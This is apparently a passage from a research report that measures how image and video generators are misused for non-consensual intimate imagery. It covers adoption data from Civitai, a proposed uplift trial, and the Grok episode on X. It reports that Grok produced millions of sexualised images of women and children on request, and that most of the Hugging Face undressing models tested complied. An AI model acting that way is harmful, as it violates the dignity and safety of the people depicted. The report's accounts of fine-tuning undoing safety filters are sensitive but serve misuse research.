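Researchers have also used shared lists of prompts to compare how often generators make inappropriate images. "Unsafe Diffusion" (2023), by Qu, Shen and colleagues, tested four generators on the same prompts and counted pictures that were sexual, violent, disturbing, hateful or political. About 14.6% of all the pictures were unsafe by this definition, and Stable Diffusion had the highest rate, at 18.9%. "T2ISafety" (2025), by Li and colleagues, compared twelve diffusion models and still found a tendency to produce toxic pictures.

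The overall percentage depends heavily on the prompts. "Unsafe Diffusion" used both ordinary captions and prompts from an internet forum known for abuse, so a different mixture would have given a different result. Separate rates for the two kinds of prompt would be more useful, because the first shows how often a model gives people something they didn't ask for and the second shows how easily someone can get an abusive picture on purpose.

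Modest differences between models matter less in the second case, because an abuser can try again. Suppose one model produces the unwanted content in 15% of attempts and another in 19%, and attempts are independent. Someone who makes ten attempts succeeds at least once 80% of the time with the first model and 88% with the second. If a filter blocked the same request every time, the attempts would be far from independent, and the filter would protect much better than its average rate suggests.

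An open-weight model that rarely produces deceptive or inappropriate images at release may also do so more often after fine-tuning. Testers can't lawfully make the most serious material, so they have to infer a model's ability to produce it from refusals and related harmless abilities, such as keeping a face recognisable.

### Do newer generators fool more people?

To find out whether viewers would believe a generator's pictures, which a refusal rate doesn't measure, researchers have to show people both generated pictures and genuine photographs and ask which are which. The results can show what a new release adds only if the researchers compare its pictures with an older generator's.

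Generated close-up portraits may have had little room left to improve by 2022. Nightingale and Farid reported that year that people could tell faces made by StyleGAN2 from real ones only 48% of the time, no better than guessing. StyleGAN2 is an older generator that makes faces of people who don't exist. In a larger 2025 study by Roca and colleagues at Microsoft, about 12,500 people made some 287,000 judgements about pictures from several generators and were right 62% of the time. Faces made with the older technique were among the hardest fakes to spot, harder than many pictures from newer text-to-image models.

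Newer generators deceive better than older ones, mostly because they can fake more kinds of picture. StyleGAN2 couldn't draw a chosen politician in a hospital bed, or a crowd outside a polling station. Norden found a fake document "super convincing" in 2026, and thought that its lettering might have given it away a couple of years earlier. A new model may therefore make forged memos much more convincing even if it makes portraits no more so, and researchers would have to test each kind of picture separately.

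How researchers choose the pictures also affects the result. Kamali and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with more than 50,000 participants and found that detection depended on the complexity of the scene, how long people looked, and whether someone had selected the best fakes. An abuser can generate fifty pictures and keep the best one, so a fair comparison would generate the same number of pictures with each model and test the best from each. A new model that is better only on average might lose most of its advantage in such a test.

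The experiment also needs genuine photographs, because viewers may become more or less suspicious of images in general. Suppose viewers accept 85% of photographs and 40% of fakes from the old generator as genuine. If they accept 85% of photographs and 60% of fakes from the new one, they have become worse at telling fakes from photographs, and the new generator deceives better. If they instead accept 65% of photographs and 40% of the new fakes, results for fakes alone would show no change, but viewers would be rejecting 35% of genuine photographs instead of 15%, which is itself a harm.

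Viewers can't yet rely on chatbots to spot fake pictures. The Brennan Center's researchers showed their fakes to the chatbots, and most got them wrong, even when the same chatbot had made the picture. A further test found the same weakness after a California law began requiring companies to mark generated pictures and offer detection tools.

### The missing trial

Each of these tests examined either what a tool would make or what viewers noticed. None gave ordinary people a task and measured how much a new generator helped. Greene and colleagues suggest a test closer to this, in which participants would make election pictures without being told what to type. No published trial appears to have randomly assigned volunteers to a new or an existing image generator and compared how much each helped with such a task.

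Such a trial could be harmless. Suppose an actor agrees to take part and supplies five ordinary photographs. Each volunteer has two hours and $20 to make a convincing photograph of the actor presenting a prize at a village fair that never took place. Making this picture takes much the same skills as making a harmful one, since the face has to be recognisable and the scene has to look real.

The organisers would recruit novices and experienced users, and analyse them separately. They would assign half of each group at random to the new generator and half to the best existing one that such people could realistically use. For novices that might be a free app, and for experienced users an open-weight model with its usual add-ons. The organisers would then record four things:

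- **Success:** whether most of a separate panel of viewers recognise the actor and take the picture for a photograph. The panel sees it among genuine photographs and doesn't know which generator made it.
- **Time:** how long the volunteer takes to make a picture that succeeds.
- **Cost:** what the volunteer spends on fees and computing.
- **Realism:** the share of viewers who take each picture for a photograph, including the pictures that fail.

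To support a claim of "no added capability", the organisers would have to decide before the trial how large an improvement would matter, and then show that any real improvement is smaller than that. Failing to find a significant difference isn't enough. If 50 of 100 volunteers succeeded with the old generator and 55 of 100 with the new one, the difference wouldn't be significant, but the 95% confidence interval would run from 9 points worse to 19 points better. That result would be consistent with the new generator adding nothing, but also with it helping nearly one more person in five.

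If the two generators are in fact equally good, the number of volunteers needed in each group is roughly

n = 7.85 × 2p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the success rate and d is the smallest improvement that the organisers want to rule out. The 7.85 comes from using a 95% confidence interval and accepting an 80% chance that the trial will reach the right answer. With p = 0.5 and d = 0.1, that is 7.85 × 0.5 / 0.01, or about 390 people in each group.

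| Success rate with the existing generator | Improvement to rule out | Volunteers in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 points | About 390 |
| 50% | 5 points | About 1,570 |
| 10% | 5 points | About 565 |
| 10% | 2 points | About 3,530 |

The trial in the third row needs fewer people, but ruling out a 5-point increase is a lax standard. If 10% of novices can make a convincing fake with the old generator, a 5-point increase means 50% more of them can do so with the new one. Ruling out an increase from 10% to 12% takes the 3,530 people per group in the last row, or about 7,060 in all. That is a large trial, but each volunteer needs only a computer and an afternoon, and a company with millions of users could recruit them easily.

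Measuring completion time takes fewer participants if nearly everybody can finish the task. About 200 people in each group would be enough to rule out a 20% time saving, assuming most people's times fall within a factor of a little over two of the typical time. Time may also reveal more than other measures about a model whose pictures are no better than its predecessor's.

A developer could fairly claim "no added capability" for this task if the trial ruled out a meaningful gain on all four measures for both novices and experienced users. If success rates were equal but novices finished in half the time, the claim would be true of quality but not of the effort required.

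The trial would still not test the safeguards, because a request for a prize pumpkin won't trigger a filter. The organisers would also need to run a refusal test, like the Brennan Center's, on the same two generators. For an open-weight model, they should also repeat the trial some months later, using any add-ons and simpler apps that other people had built by then.

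## Which open models are adopted for sexual imagery

No trial has tested whether releasing another image generator adds to misuse, but people who make sexual images with open-weight models have been choosing between generators for more than four years, and some of the sites where they share their work publish counts. People who make explicit images almost completely ignored one successor to Stable Diffusion 1.x and adopted another in large numbers. These counts help to test the claim that later open-weight models made no difference to sexual abuse once Stable Diffusion 1.x was public, because abusers who believed that would have had little reason to move to newer models.

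### Three generations of Stable Diffusion

Stability AI released the 1.x versions of Stable Diffusion between August and October 2022, version 2.0 that November, and SDXL in July 2023. The company used a classifier to filter explicit pictures out of the training data for version 2.0.

Kamachee and colleagues compared the three generations on Civitai, the most popular site for sharing variants of image generators. They searched the site for explicit images using three terms and added up the results it reported for each generation. They also counted the variants tagged as explicit and calculated their ratio to all other variants. The last row of the table is the number of explicit variants divided by that ratio.

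| | Stable Diffusion 1.x | Stable Diffusion 2.x | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit pictures in the training data | Many | Filtered out | Not documented |
| Search results for explicit images | At least 179,345 | 128 | At least 300,000 |
| Variants tagged as explicit | 37,075 | 186 | 19,015 |
| Explicit variants for each other variant | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| Other variants (implied) | About 76,000 | About 930 | About 28,000 |

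Civitai shows at most 100,000 results per search. One of the three searches for 1.x hit that limit and, judging by the SDXL total, all three of its searches did too, so both totals are minimums. SDXL still seems to be ahead, because the two 1.x searches that stayed under the limit returned 79,345 results in total, while the same two for SDXL apparently returned at least 200,000. The same picture can appear in more than one search, so these totals may count some pictures more than once.

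Given the tiny figure for 2.x, its release probably added very few abusive images directly, even allowing for images that people never posted. The huge figure for SDXL doesn't show that its release added many, because people might have made some or all of those images with another model if SDXL hadn't been available.

SDXL's popularity shows that many users didn't consider 1.x an adequate equivalent. The older model was free, needed less powerful hardware and already had thousands of explicit variants, but people still made another 19,015 for SDXL, so they must have found it better or easier in some way.

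Many people also kept using older models. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) lists the 30 most downloaded add-ons on Civitai as of January 2025, and at least 22 were for Stable Diffusion 1.5. Lifetime totals favour older files, and many of the 30 were general tools for improving pictures, but the old model was clearly still in use.

### How much of this was the filter?

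Kamachee and colleagues call the comparison a success story for filtering, though they acknowledge that changes in architecture and the community's preferences may also have contributed. Their figures suggest that a lack of explicit ability was not the only cause, since version 2.x attracted only 930 variants of any kind. If its users had made explicit variants at the same rate as users of 1.x (49%), there would have been about 460 instead of 186. The rate fell by more than half, but most of the drop from 37,075 explicit variants to 186 happened because few people wanted to build on 2.x at all.

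The filter may have caused some of that general unpopularity. Kamachee and colleagues quote people who complained online that version 2.0 couldn't make explicit content, including one who said users had abandoned it for this reason. But people also complained about how it handled celebrities and artists' styles. Version 2.0 had a new text encoder, the component that interprets the prompt, and responded less well to many familiar names. That could have put off people who wanted pictures of celebrities even if the training data had included a lot of explicit material.

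When Stability AI released version 2.1 in December 2022, it also acknowledged that the filter had removed a great many pictures of people from the training data. A strict filter removes portraits and pictures of swimmers as well as pornography, and the loss of quality may have led some ordinary users to return to 1.x.

SDXL doesn't settle whether unfiltered training data leads people to use a model for explicit images, because Stability AI didn't say how it had handled such images in SDXL's training data. Kamachee and colleagues think the company went back to including them after the backlash against Stable Diffusion 2.0, and cite how people used SDXL as evidence. They may well be right, but that use can't also be independent evidence that unfiltered data leads to it.

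People who disliked 2.x could also easily keep using 1.x. Fine-tuning can restore much of what a filter removes, but hardly anyone will do that work if an unfiltered model is free. If Stability AI had filtered its data from the start, the same people might have fine-tuned the filtered model instead. The 128 search results are therefore good evidence that a filtered model adds little to misuse when an unfiltered one is already public, but they may overstate how much abuse filtering would prevent if every developer did it.

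### Variants of real people, and the arrival of Flux

Kamachee and colleagues used explicit content as a proxy for NCII because searching for NCII itself raises legal and ethical problems. Many of the explicit images show cartoon characters or people who don't exist, and Wagner and Cetinic found the tag "anime" on 32% of the models on Civitai. The proxy could mislead if one model is popular for explicit cartoons and another for explicit pictures of classmates.

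Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, came closer by counting variants made to depict identifiable people. They used Civitai's data to find every variant tagged by its uploader as showing a celebrity. Users uploaded 34,439 of these between the site's launch in November 2022 and December 2024, and people downloaded them 14.9 million times. Wagner and Cetinic used a different label, Civitai's flag for real people, and found almost the same number, 33,804. Both counts predate Civitai's ban on such variants in May 2025.

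The term "celebrity" was used loosely, as at least one of the people depicted had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Of the 100 most downloaded variants, 97 depicted women, one depicted a man and two depicted groups. Not every download led to a sexual image, and Hawkins and colleagues didn't generate images with the variants, so they don't know how many would produce one. Uploaders tagged 14.5% of the variants as "sexy", but they had a reason to avoid such tags because the site banned sexual images of real people.

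Uploads of these variants jumped in August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released its first Flux models, and reached almost 2,400 in December. To see how much Flux contributed, Hawkins and colleagues took a smaller sample of variants with "Flux", "Stable Diffusion" or "SD" in their names and labelled them by hand. The table gives the results for Civitai.

| Add-ons on Civitai to December 2024 | Stable Diffusion | Flux |
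|---|---|---|
| In the sample | 7,119 | 3,072 |
| Made to depict a real person | 799 (11%) | 1,085 (35%) |
| Downloads of those | 759,049 | 721,705 |

Flux had been out for about five months and Civitai for about 26, so the Flux variants were downloaded at roughly five times the monthly rate. The share of new Flux add-ons that depicted real people was also rising, and reached 44.3% in December. Hawkins and colleagues think Flux was a turning point because it made better pictures and was cheap to fine-tune.

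The sample is a weak basis for that comparison, though. It contains fewer than 1,900 variants of real people, equal to about 5% of the number with the celebrity tag. It also probably misses far more of the older variants, because uploaders had no reason to put the model's name in the title in early 2023, when nearly everything ran on Stable Diffusion. By late 2024, they had a good reason to include "Flux", to distinguish their variants from everything else on the site. Hawkins and colleagues also left out add-ons with fewer than 250 downloads, which has the opposite effect because new ones had had less time to reach that number.

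Even an accurate count of uploads could mislead, because an add-on works only with a compatible model. People who moved from Stable Diffusion to Flux had to remake their add-ons, so migration alone would also produce a burst of uploads, depicting the same people as before. A better measure would be the number of people depicted for the first time each month. Wagner and Cetinic have shown that a similar count is possible. They used three language models to identify the person each variant depicts, discarded cases where the models gave different answers, and merged duplicates, which left 8,243 individuals. They didn't break the number down by month, but their records include the dates.

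### Which models make the images themselves

The number of variants may be a poor measure of what people make with them. In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) examined NCII directly, on an anonymous forum where people ask strangers to make it. Over 41 days in early 2026, they identified 15,902 images and 8,203 videos. They then used a commercial detector that estimates which model produced an image.

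The detector attributed 42.4% of the fully generated images to the Stable Diffusion family and 15.3% to Flux. SDXL accounted for 36.4% of the images of celebrities and 18.2% of those of other people, which implies roughly 27% overall and about 16% for the other Stable Diffusion models. So SDXL had overtaken the model that was supposed to make it redundant, both in actual abuse and in explicit images generally.

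But Flux had not overtaken SDXL, despite the rush of uploads in 2024 and its large lead in picture quality. This gives some support to developers who say that one more open model would change little. People who already know a model and have a big collection of add-ons for it don't automatically switch to a better one.

Cui and colleagues attribute SDXL's high share of celebrity images to the many add-ons that depict particular celebrities. Private individuals made up 56% of the people targeted across images and videos. Most private individuals have no such add-on, and people increasingly depict them with tools that work from a single photograph. A new model that is better at depicting someone from one photograph might therefore add more harm than one that only produces better images.

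However, Cui and colleagues assigned each image to whichever model the detector ranked first, so if the detector can't recognise a very new model, it may attribute that model's images to an older related one. They also had to leave out 2,363 images in which someone had altered only part of a real photograph, because the detector often classifies these as real. Such images are an important part of the problem, and nobody knows which models made them.

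### Open-weight video

Explicit use of open video generators is also concentrated in a few model families. Kamachee and colleagues measured how often ten families of open-weight video generators, each with more than 10,000 downloads in the previous month, appeared in explicit and ordinary settings. The table gives four families' shares of the explicit material, with their shares of the ordinary material in brackets. The other six had smaller shares of the explicit material in nearly every case.

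| Family | Mentions in discussion groups | Variants on Civitai and an archive | Videos on Civitai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x (Alibaba) | 40% (16%) | 62% (41%) | 94% (91%) |
| Stable Video Diffusion (Stability AI) | 46% (24%) | 8% (9%) | – |
| HunyuanVideo (Tencent) | 6% (9%) | 16% (24%) | 5% (3%) |
| LTX-Video (Lightricks) | 0.5% (11%) | 6% (3%) | 1% (6%) |

Wan dominates, but measures differ on how much it is favoured for explicit material in particular. Its share of mentions is two and a half times as high in explicit groups as in ordinary ones. On Civitai, however, it is nearly as dominant among ordinary videos as among explicit ones, so it seems to be popular there for all kinds of video.

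Cui and colleagues' count of abusive videos agrees with this. The detector attributed 66.5% of them to Wan and 7.3% to HunyuanVideo, which came second. Tencent had released HunyuanVideo in December 2024, a few months before the first Wan 2.x model, so Alibaba could have said at Wan's release that a comparable open model already existed. Yet by early 2026, abusers were choosing Wan about nine times as often. This shows that people who misuse models can strongly prefer one of two that a developer might call comparable. It doesn't show how many of the videos they would have made with HunyuanVideo if Wan had never appeared.

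Wan also makes it harder to generalise from Stable Diffusion 2.x, because Alibaba said it had filtered inappropriate content out of all the training data. The company gave no details and didn't reply when Kamachee and colleagues asked for them. The filter may have been lax. It may also have been reasonable, and people fine-tuned the model anyway because no older open video generator was good enough to go back to. If so, filtering training data does much less to prevent misuse of an outstanding model than of a mediocre one.

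None of the developers of the ten video model families reported testing how quickly fine-tuning could undo their safeguards. Besides filtering the training data, developers can try to remove a model's ability to generate explicit content after training. Most methods for this are still brittle, but Kamachee and colleagues cite one that withstood up to 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on explicit pictures.

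### Requests from people who can't make the images

Most people who asked for images on the forum apparently couldn't make them. Cui and colleagues counted 16,876 requests and found answers to 22.6% of them, though the true rate is probably higher because their face-matching software misses some answers. People also offer rewards on Civitai for work they want done. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) found that most of these offers were for LoRA add-ons, which suggests that many users want a tool they can't or won't make themselves.

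Unanswered requests are potential growth, because the people behind them may start making images alone if a tool becomes easy enough.

In *Unmoderated by Design*, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) investigated tools of that kind for AI Forensics, a European non-profit. They looked at Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open AI models. It also hosts Spaces, free web pages where anyone can run a model without installing it. Spaces remove most of the obstacles to using an open-weight model, including the need for a good graphics card.

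*Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) describes a study in which researchers collected the most-liked Hugging Face Spaces in 14 categories in June 2026 and had a language model read the code of those that produce images or video. Only 3% of these checked the output for explicit content, and none checked the request or the uploaded picture. The researchers then gave the models behind nine prominent image-editing Spaces an AI-generated picture of a person and asked each, in plain words, to undress the person. Seven complied. ChatGPT and Gemini refuse such requests, according to the article.

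Bouchaud and Semenzin put up their own image-editing Spaces to find out what visitors wanted. The Spaces recorded each request and returned an error message instead of a picture. In a week they collected 1,081 different requests. A language model classed 73% of them as sexual, and 83% of those, or about 61% of all requests, were to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the uploaded picture. Of the sexual requests, 6.7% concerned a minor. Recognisable public figures appeared in only 3.6% of requests, though it's unclear how many of the other people pictured were real.

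Bouchaud and Semenzin regard the 73% as a lower bound for Spaces of this kind, since they hadn't advertised theirs as sexual. The figure is much weaker evidence about image editing in general, because people whom ChatGPT has refused have a particular reason to look elsewhere, while those who want to remove a background can use any mainstream app. To protect privacy, Bouchaud and Semenzin kept no record of who sent what, so a few persistent users could account for many of the requests, especially since every attempt failed and gave users a reason to try again.

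The developer of an eighth such tool could argue that it adds little to the seven already available. That argument is much weaker for Hugging Face, which hosts all seven and can act on them at once. In August, AI Forensics built a prototype that automatically tests Spaces for this ability, so screening them seems feasible.

### Migration or growth?

To tell migration from growth, researchers would have to follow the same users before and after a release. Wagner and Cetinic have already collected much of the necessary data. Their records of more than 40 million images on Civitai include the username, the date and the settings, often including the model. Suppose users would have posted 12,000 explicit images in a month with the older models, but a new model comes out and they post 7,000 with the older models and 9,000 with the new one. Of the 9,000 images made with the new model, 5,000 are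 migration and 4,000 are growth.

The 12,000 figure is harder to interpret because it is a forecast. The share of Civitai's images that the site rated as not safe for work rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024. An earlier study that Wagner and Cetinic cite put it at 73% in April 2024, so most of the increase came before Flux existed. Anyone who simply compared the months before and after August 2024, when Flux was released, would attribute to Flux a trend that was already well under way.

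Researchers could use usernames to match accounts that took up Flux with similar accounts that didn't, and check whether total output rose more in the first group. New accounts are harder to interpret, because they may belong to new abusers or to people who had been using Stable Diffusion privately for two years. If the sites keep download logs by account, they could at least see whether people who downloaded Flux variants depicting a real person had previously downloaded similar variants of older models.

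None of this would count victims, and Civitai is a poor place to count them because people who make sexual pictures of real people have to post them elsewhere. The forum that Cui and colleagues studied contains such pictures. Users posted 91% of the messages anonymously, so tracking individual users is nearly impossible, but the people in the pictures can be counted. Cui and colleagues already use face matching to pair requests with answers. If they repeated their survey before and after a major open-weight release, the same technique could show whether the number of different people depicted rises as the new model's share rises.

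## What happened when tools appeared or were withdrawn

Counts of variants and downloads can't easily show whether misuse has grown or just moved between tools. Sudden changes in access are better evidence, because the number of people who want to abuse someone probably doesn't change much from one week to the next. If abuse multiplies within days of a tool's release, the tool or the publicity around it is the likely cause. If a popular site closes and people continue elsewhere at the same rate, they had good substitutes. Both inferences require figures for other tools in the same weeks, which are usually missing.

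### Grok on X

On 29 December 2025, Elon Musk's social network X gave its users a one-click feature for altering photographs with the chatbot Grok, according to The Independent. Users could also reply to somebody's photograph and ask Grok's public account to change it, and Grok would post the altered picture in the same thread.

*Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, New York Times, 2026) dates the surge of interest in Grok's image generation to 31 December, when Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini. Over the next nine days, Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, about fourteen times the 311,762 it had posted in the previous nine. Many users asked it to undress women and children in photographs or put them in sexual poses.

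The Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, the campaign group that had tested election pictures in 2024, each estimated how many of the images were sexualised.

| | New York Times | Center for Countering Digital Hate |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 31 December to 8 January | 29 December to 8 January |
| Images Grok posted | 4.4 million | 4.6 million |
| Images classified | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January | A random sample of 20,000 |
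| Who counts | Women | Women, men and children |
| Share sexualised | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated total | At least 1.8 million | 3.0 million |

The two totals differ mostly because the Times left out pictures of men, and the two extra days add little. Newswav reports that the center's figure includes almost two million images of women, or about 43% of everything Grok posted, which is very close to the Times's 41%.

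Both used AI models to classify the pictures and people to check some of the results. Sampling error hardly affects the center's 65%, but it makes the estimate of images of children less certain. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, the center found 101 sexualised pictures in its sample that appeared to show children, and scaled this up to 23,338. With so few cases, the true number could plausibly be from 19,000 to 28,000, even if the center judged every age correctly.

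The center defines "sexualised" broadly. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, the term covers realistic pictures of people in sexual positions or situations, in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, or with sexual fluids. Musk's picture of himself in a bikini would count. The center also didn't look at what users had asked for, so its estimate includes pictures of invented people and users' altered photographs of themselves. The number of non-consensual pictures must therefore be lower.

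A narrower definition can change the count a lot. Kamachee and colleagues cite deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh's count of 7,751 sexualised images in one hour on 8 January, which they describe as the peak. The center's total implies a higher average, about 11,400 an hour over eleven days.

### After the limits

X restricted Grok's image generation to paying users on 8 or 9 January (sources differ). Conger and colleagues say this significantly reduced the number of images. On 14 January, X said it would no longer let anyone use Grok's account to make pictures of real people in revealing clothing. Grok then mostly ignored requests for bikini pictures but still produced images for some milder requests.

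Neither limit covered Grok's separate app and website, where people could still make sexual pictures in private, so the fall on X may overstate the fall in production. The fall on X did reduce public humiliation, a large part of the harm. However, Engadget reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in the center's sample were still accessible on X on 15 January.

The best later measurement comes from Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*. They collected about two million of Grok's public conversations between 19 February and 27 March 2026, and could analyse 50,041 in which Grok had made an image. A model flagged 2,643 of these as NCII, and a researcher checked each one and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the 50,041. Excluding 57 in which the user claimed to be the person in the picture, the share is 2.94%.

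The drop from 65% of images to 3% doesn't measure the effect of the limits, because the two figures use different definitions of abuse. Fontana and colleagues counted a case only if the user had explicitly asked for intimate imagery of a real person and Grok had produced it, so many of the center's swimwear pictures wouldn't qualify. Their figure does help to set a rough lower bound for January. If only 3% of the 4.6 million images had met the narrower definition, that would be about 140,000 in eleven days, and the share was probably higher before the limits.

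Repeat users made much of what remained. The 1,526 cases came from 839 users, but 170 repeat users accounted for 56% of the cases, and the nine most active for 20%. The real concentration is probably higher, because the sample would have missed many other requests by users who appear in it only once. This is roughly what one would expect if a charge drives away casual users and leaves determined ones. But without the same breakdown for early January, it is hard to tell how much the mix of users had changed.

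Regulators have moved much more slowly than X did. Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States opened investigations in January, and LexisNexis reports that several countries banned Grok. Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater (*Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X*, Indonesia Tribune, 2026). By mid-October, it was still deciding whether X had broken the law, according to *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (The News International, 2026). The article also cites a Reuters finding that Grok still made sexualised pictures of people after users said the subjects had not consented.

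The European Commission's investigation was still open on 3 December 2026, when Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, examined X's mandatory risk assessment reports. X had not assessed Grok in any of the three reports so far, and in one it rated the spread of CSAM a "low risk item". Vergnolle describes the 23,000 images of children as CSAM, though the center's category was wider and some of the images may not meet a legal definition.

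X itself changed the feature, under pressure from investigations and public anger. No regulator had ruled by the time of the fall in January, so a ruling can't explain it.

### Why so many images, if the tools already existed?

Everything Grok did to these photographs was already possible elsewhere. Undressing sites were drawing tens of millions of visitors by 2023. Hawkins and colleagues concluded that by 2025 people needed little time, computing power or expertise to make a model variant that depicts a chosen person. Even on X the ability wasn't entirely new. Kamachee and colleagues cite a 2025 article from the news site 404 Media about Grok publicly removing women's clothes in images there. On 28 December, a developer could have cited all this to predict that the new feature would change nothing.

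Past use of Grok would also have been reassuring. In Kamachee and colleagues' November 2025 count of Reddit mentions of video generators, Grok's share in explicit groups was only 0.58 times its share in ordinary ones, while Wan's was 1.39 times.

Grok differed from the existing tools mainly in ease of use, because it combined four steps into one. Fontana and colleagues write that people previously had to get a tool, find and upload a photograph, make the picture in private, and post it somewhere else.

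| | Undressing sites | Open-weight models | Grok on X before the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Many charge | Free, with a suitable computer | Free |
| Effort | Find a site and upload a photograph | Install software and often find or make an add-on | Reply to a post that contains the photograph |
| Where the picture appears | In private, until the user shares it | In private, until the user shares it | In public, in the same thread |
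| Seeing others do it | Rare, unless people go looking | Rare, unless people go looking | Common in an ordinary feed |

The last row may matter most. The center's count starts two days before the Times's but is only about 0.2 million larger. If the two are comparable, Grok posted roughly 100,000 images a day on 29 and 30 December, when the feature was available but Musk hadn't yet shared his picture, and almost 500,000 a day over the next nine days. On these figures, most of the surge came after a famous person had demonstrated the feature publicly. The comparison is rough because the counts come from different suppliers, and use of a new feature would probably have grown over New Year anyway. But it suggests that publicity caused a good part of the surge, which an assessment of the model, or even of the button, would have missed.

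It is unclear how many of Grok's sexualised images replaced ones that people would have made with other tools. Conger and colleagues compare Grok's 1.8 million images in nine days with MrDeepfakes, one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes, which hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. Grok's total is enormous by comparison, but MrDeepfakes was a public collection, and most people who use undressing sites don't publish the results there. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that ten leading undressing sites had over 38 million visits in October 2026, or about 1.2 million a day. If one visit in six produced a picture, those sites would match Grok's 200,000 sexualised images of women a day, every day of the year. The number of images Grok produced may therefore not have been exceptional, although they were exceptionally public.

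Existing tools were already producing so many images that many users could have switched from one to another. Some people who had been paying an undressing site surely did switch to a free tool, but I would not expect switching to explain most of the pictures.

Many of the images showed people in swimwear, which can be made without an undressing site. Many users were also copying a joke or joining in harassment that depended on the woman and her followers seeing it, and an undressing site doesn't offer that audience. Most of the sexualised images were therefore probably additional, but the share could be much lower for the most explicit ones.

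Daily traffic figures for other services would do much to settle this. Web analytics companies estimate visits to undressing sites, so researchers could compare December 2025 to February 2026 with the same weeks a year earlier, but nobody appears to have published such a comparison. If Grok replaced those sites, their traffic should have dipped from 31 December and recovered after the limits. If each Grok picture had replaced one visit, visits would have fallen by about a sixth, assuming traffic was similar to October 2026. Flat traffic would suggest that most of Grok's pictures were additional. A rise that outlasted the limits would be the worst result, because it would mean Grok had introduced people to the other tools. X could add the number of different people depicted and the share of requests that came from accounts that had never made such requests before.

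The episode is strong evidence that a new tool can add to harm even when the ability already exists, at least when the tool is a free feature inside a huge social network. It is much weaker evidence that the same is true of another open-weight model that few people will install.

### Civitai's ban and the 5,000 copies

Withdrawals test the same claim in reverse. If existing tools are good substitutes for one another, removing one should achieve little.

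In May 2025, Civitai banned model variants that depict real people, after new regulations and pressure from payment companies. 404 Media called the ban a major blow to people who make non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). But some of them had organised to save the variants, and re-uploaded more than 5,000 to Hugging Face. Hugging Face's rules already prohibited sexual content made without consent, but some of the files stayed up for nearly five months despite repeated removal requests, according to Kamachee and colleagues.

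The 5,000 copies equal about 15% of the celebrity variants that Hawkins and colleagues had counted on Civitai. Most of those variants therefore didn't reappear on Hugging Face, so the ban had a larger effect than headlines about re-uploading suggest. The share of actual use that survived could be much higher, though, because people would probably save the most popular variants first. Wagner and Cetinic point out that existing copies still work after a ban, and at least one unofficial archive of Civitai's files exists.

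Celebrity add-ons also seem to have stayed in use, since Cui and colleagues found fake images of celebrities about nine months after the ban. Nobody seems to have measured how many such images people made before and after the ban. Researchers could estimate its effect by comparing people who became famous before May 2025 with those who became famous later. If the ban made new variants harder to find or share, the second group should appear in fewer fakes than their fame would predict.

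### The closure of MrDeepfakes

The deepfake pornography site MrDeepfakes shut down on 5 May 2025 after a service provider withdrew its service. A week earlier, the US House of Representatives had passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured what happened next on three other sites.

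The study used a method called synthetic control. For each section devoted to sexual fakes, it weighted the site's ordinary pornography sections so that their combined activity tracked that section's activity before the House vote. It then used this combination to forecast the section's activity without the vote and the closure, and compared the forecast with actual activity over the next 23 weeks.

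| Section | Weekly activity compared with the forecast | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Site A, fakes: posts | +737 | 0.037 |
| Site A, fakes: newly active contributors | +111 | 0.037 |
| Site B, AI-generated: posts | +103 | 0.020 |
| Site B, AI-generated: newly active contributors | +11 | 0.018 |
| Site B, fakes: posts | +17 | 0.535 |
| Site B, celebrities: posts | −65 | 0.167 |
| Site C, requests: posts | +3,294 | 0.100 |

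Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro calculated the p-values by repeating the analysis on the ordinary sections and counting how many departed from their forecasts by as much. Site C had only nine usable comparison sections, so its lowest possible p-value was 0.100, and its large increase could not meet the usual 0.05 threshold. The site had also been offline for eleven days shortly before the vote.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the two events mainly moved activity to other sites. Judging by their figures, that is unlikely to be the full explanation. They cite an earlier count of 48,734 posts on MrDeepfakes, or about 134 a week over the site's seven years. Site A alone gained more than five times that many a week. Even if MrDeepfakes was much busier at the end, its former users could hardly account for the whole increase. Activity on Site A also began to diverge from the forecast in mid-March,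 weeks before either event.

Better and more popular AI tools may explain much of the growth. The comparison sections contained ordinary pornography, which a new image generator does little to increase, so any growth in AI fakes that happened at the same time as the vote and the closure would look like their effect. The comparison also can't show whether there would have been even more fakes if MrDeepfakes had stayed open.

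Still, if the closure had deterred many people, activity on these sites should not have kept growing so strongly. The study is weaker evidence about the Act because it tested the effect of the law's announcement and ended before May 2026, when platforms' duty to remove reported images began.

### Undressing sites and the European ban

The European Union's ban on AI tools for making NCII and CSAM took effect on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). Companies that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover. NewsIreland.EU reports that nine of the ten leading undressing sites were still online in the EU on the ban's first afternoon. The other, which was subject to Estonian law, seemed to have gone offline.

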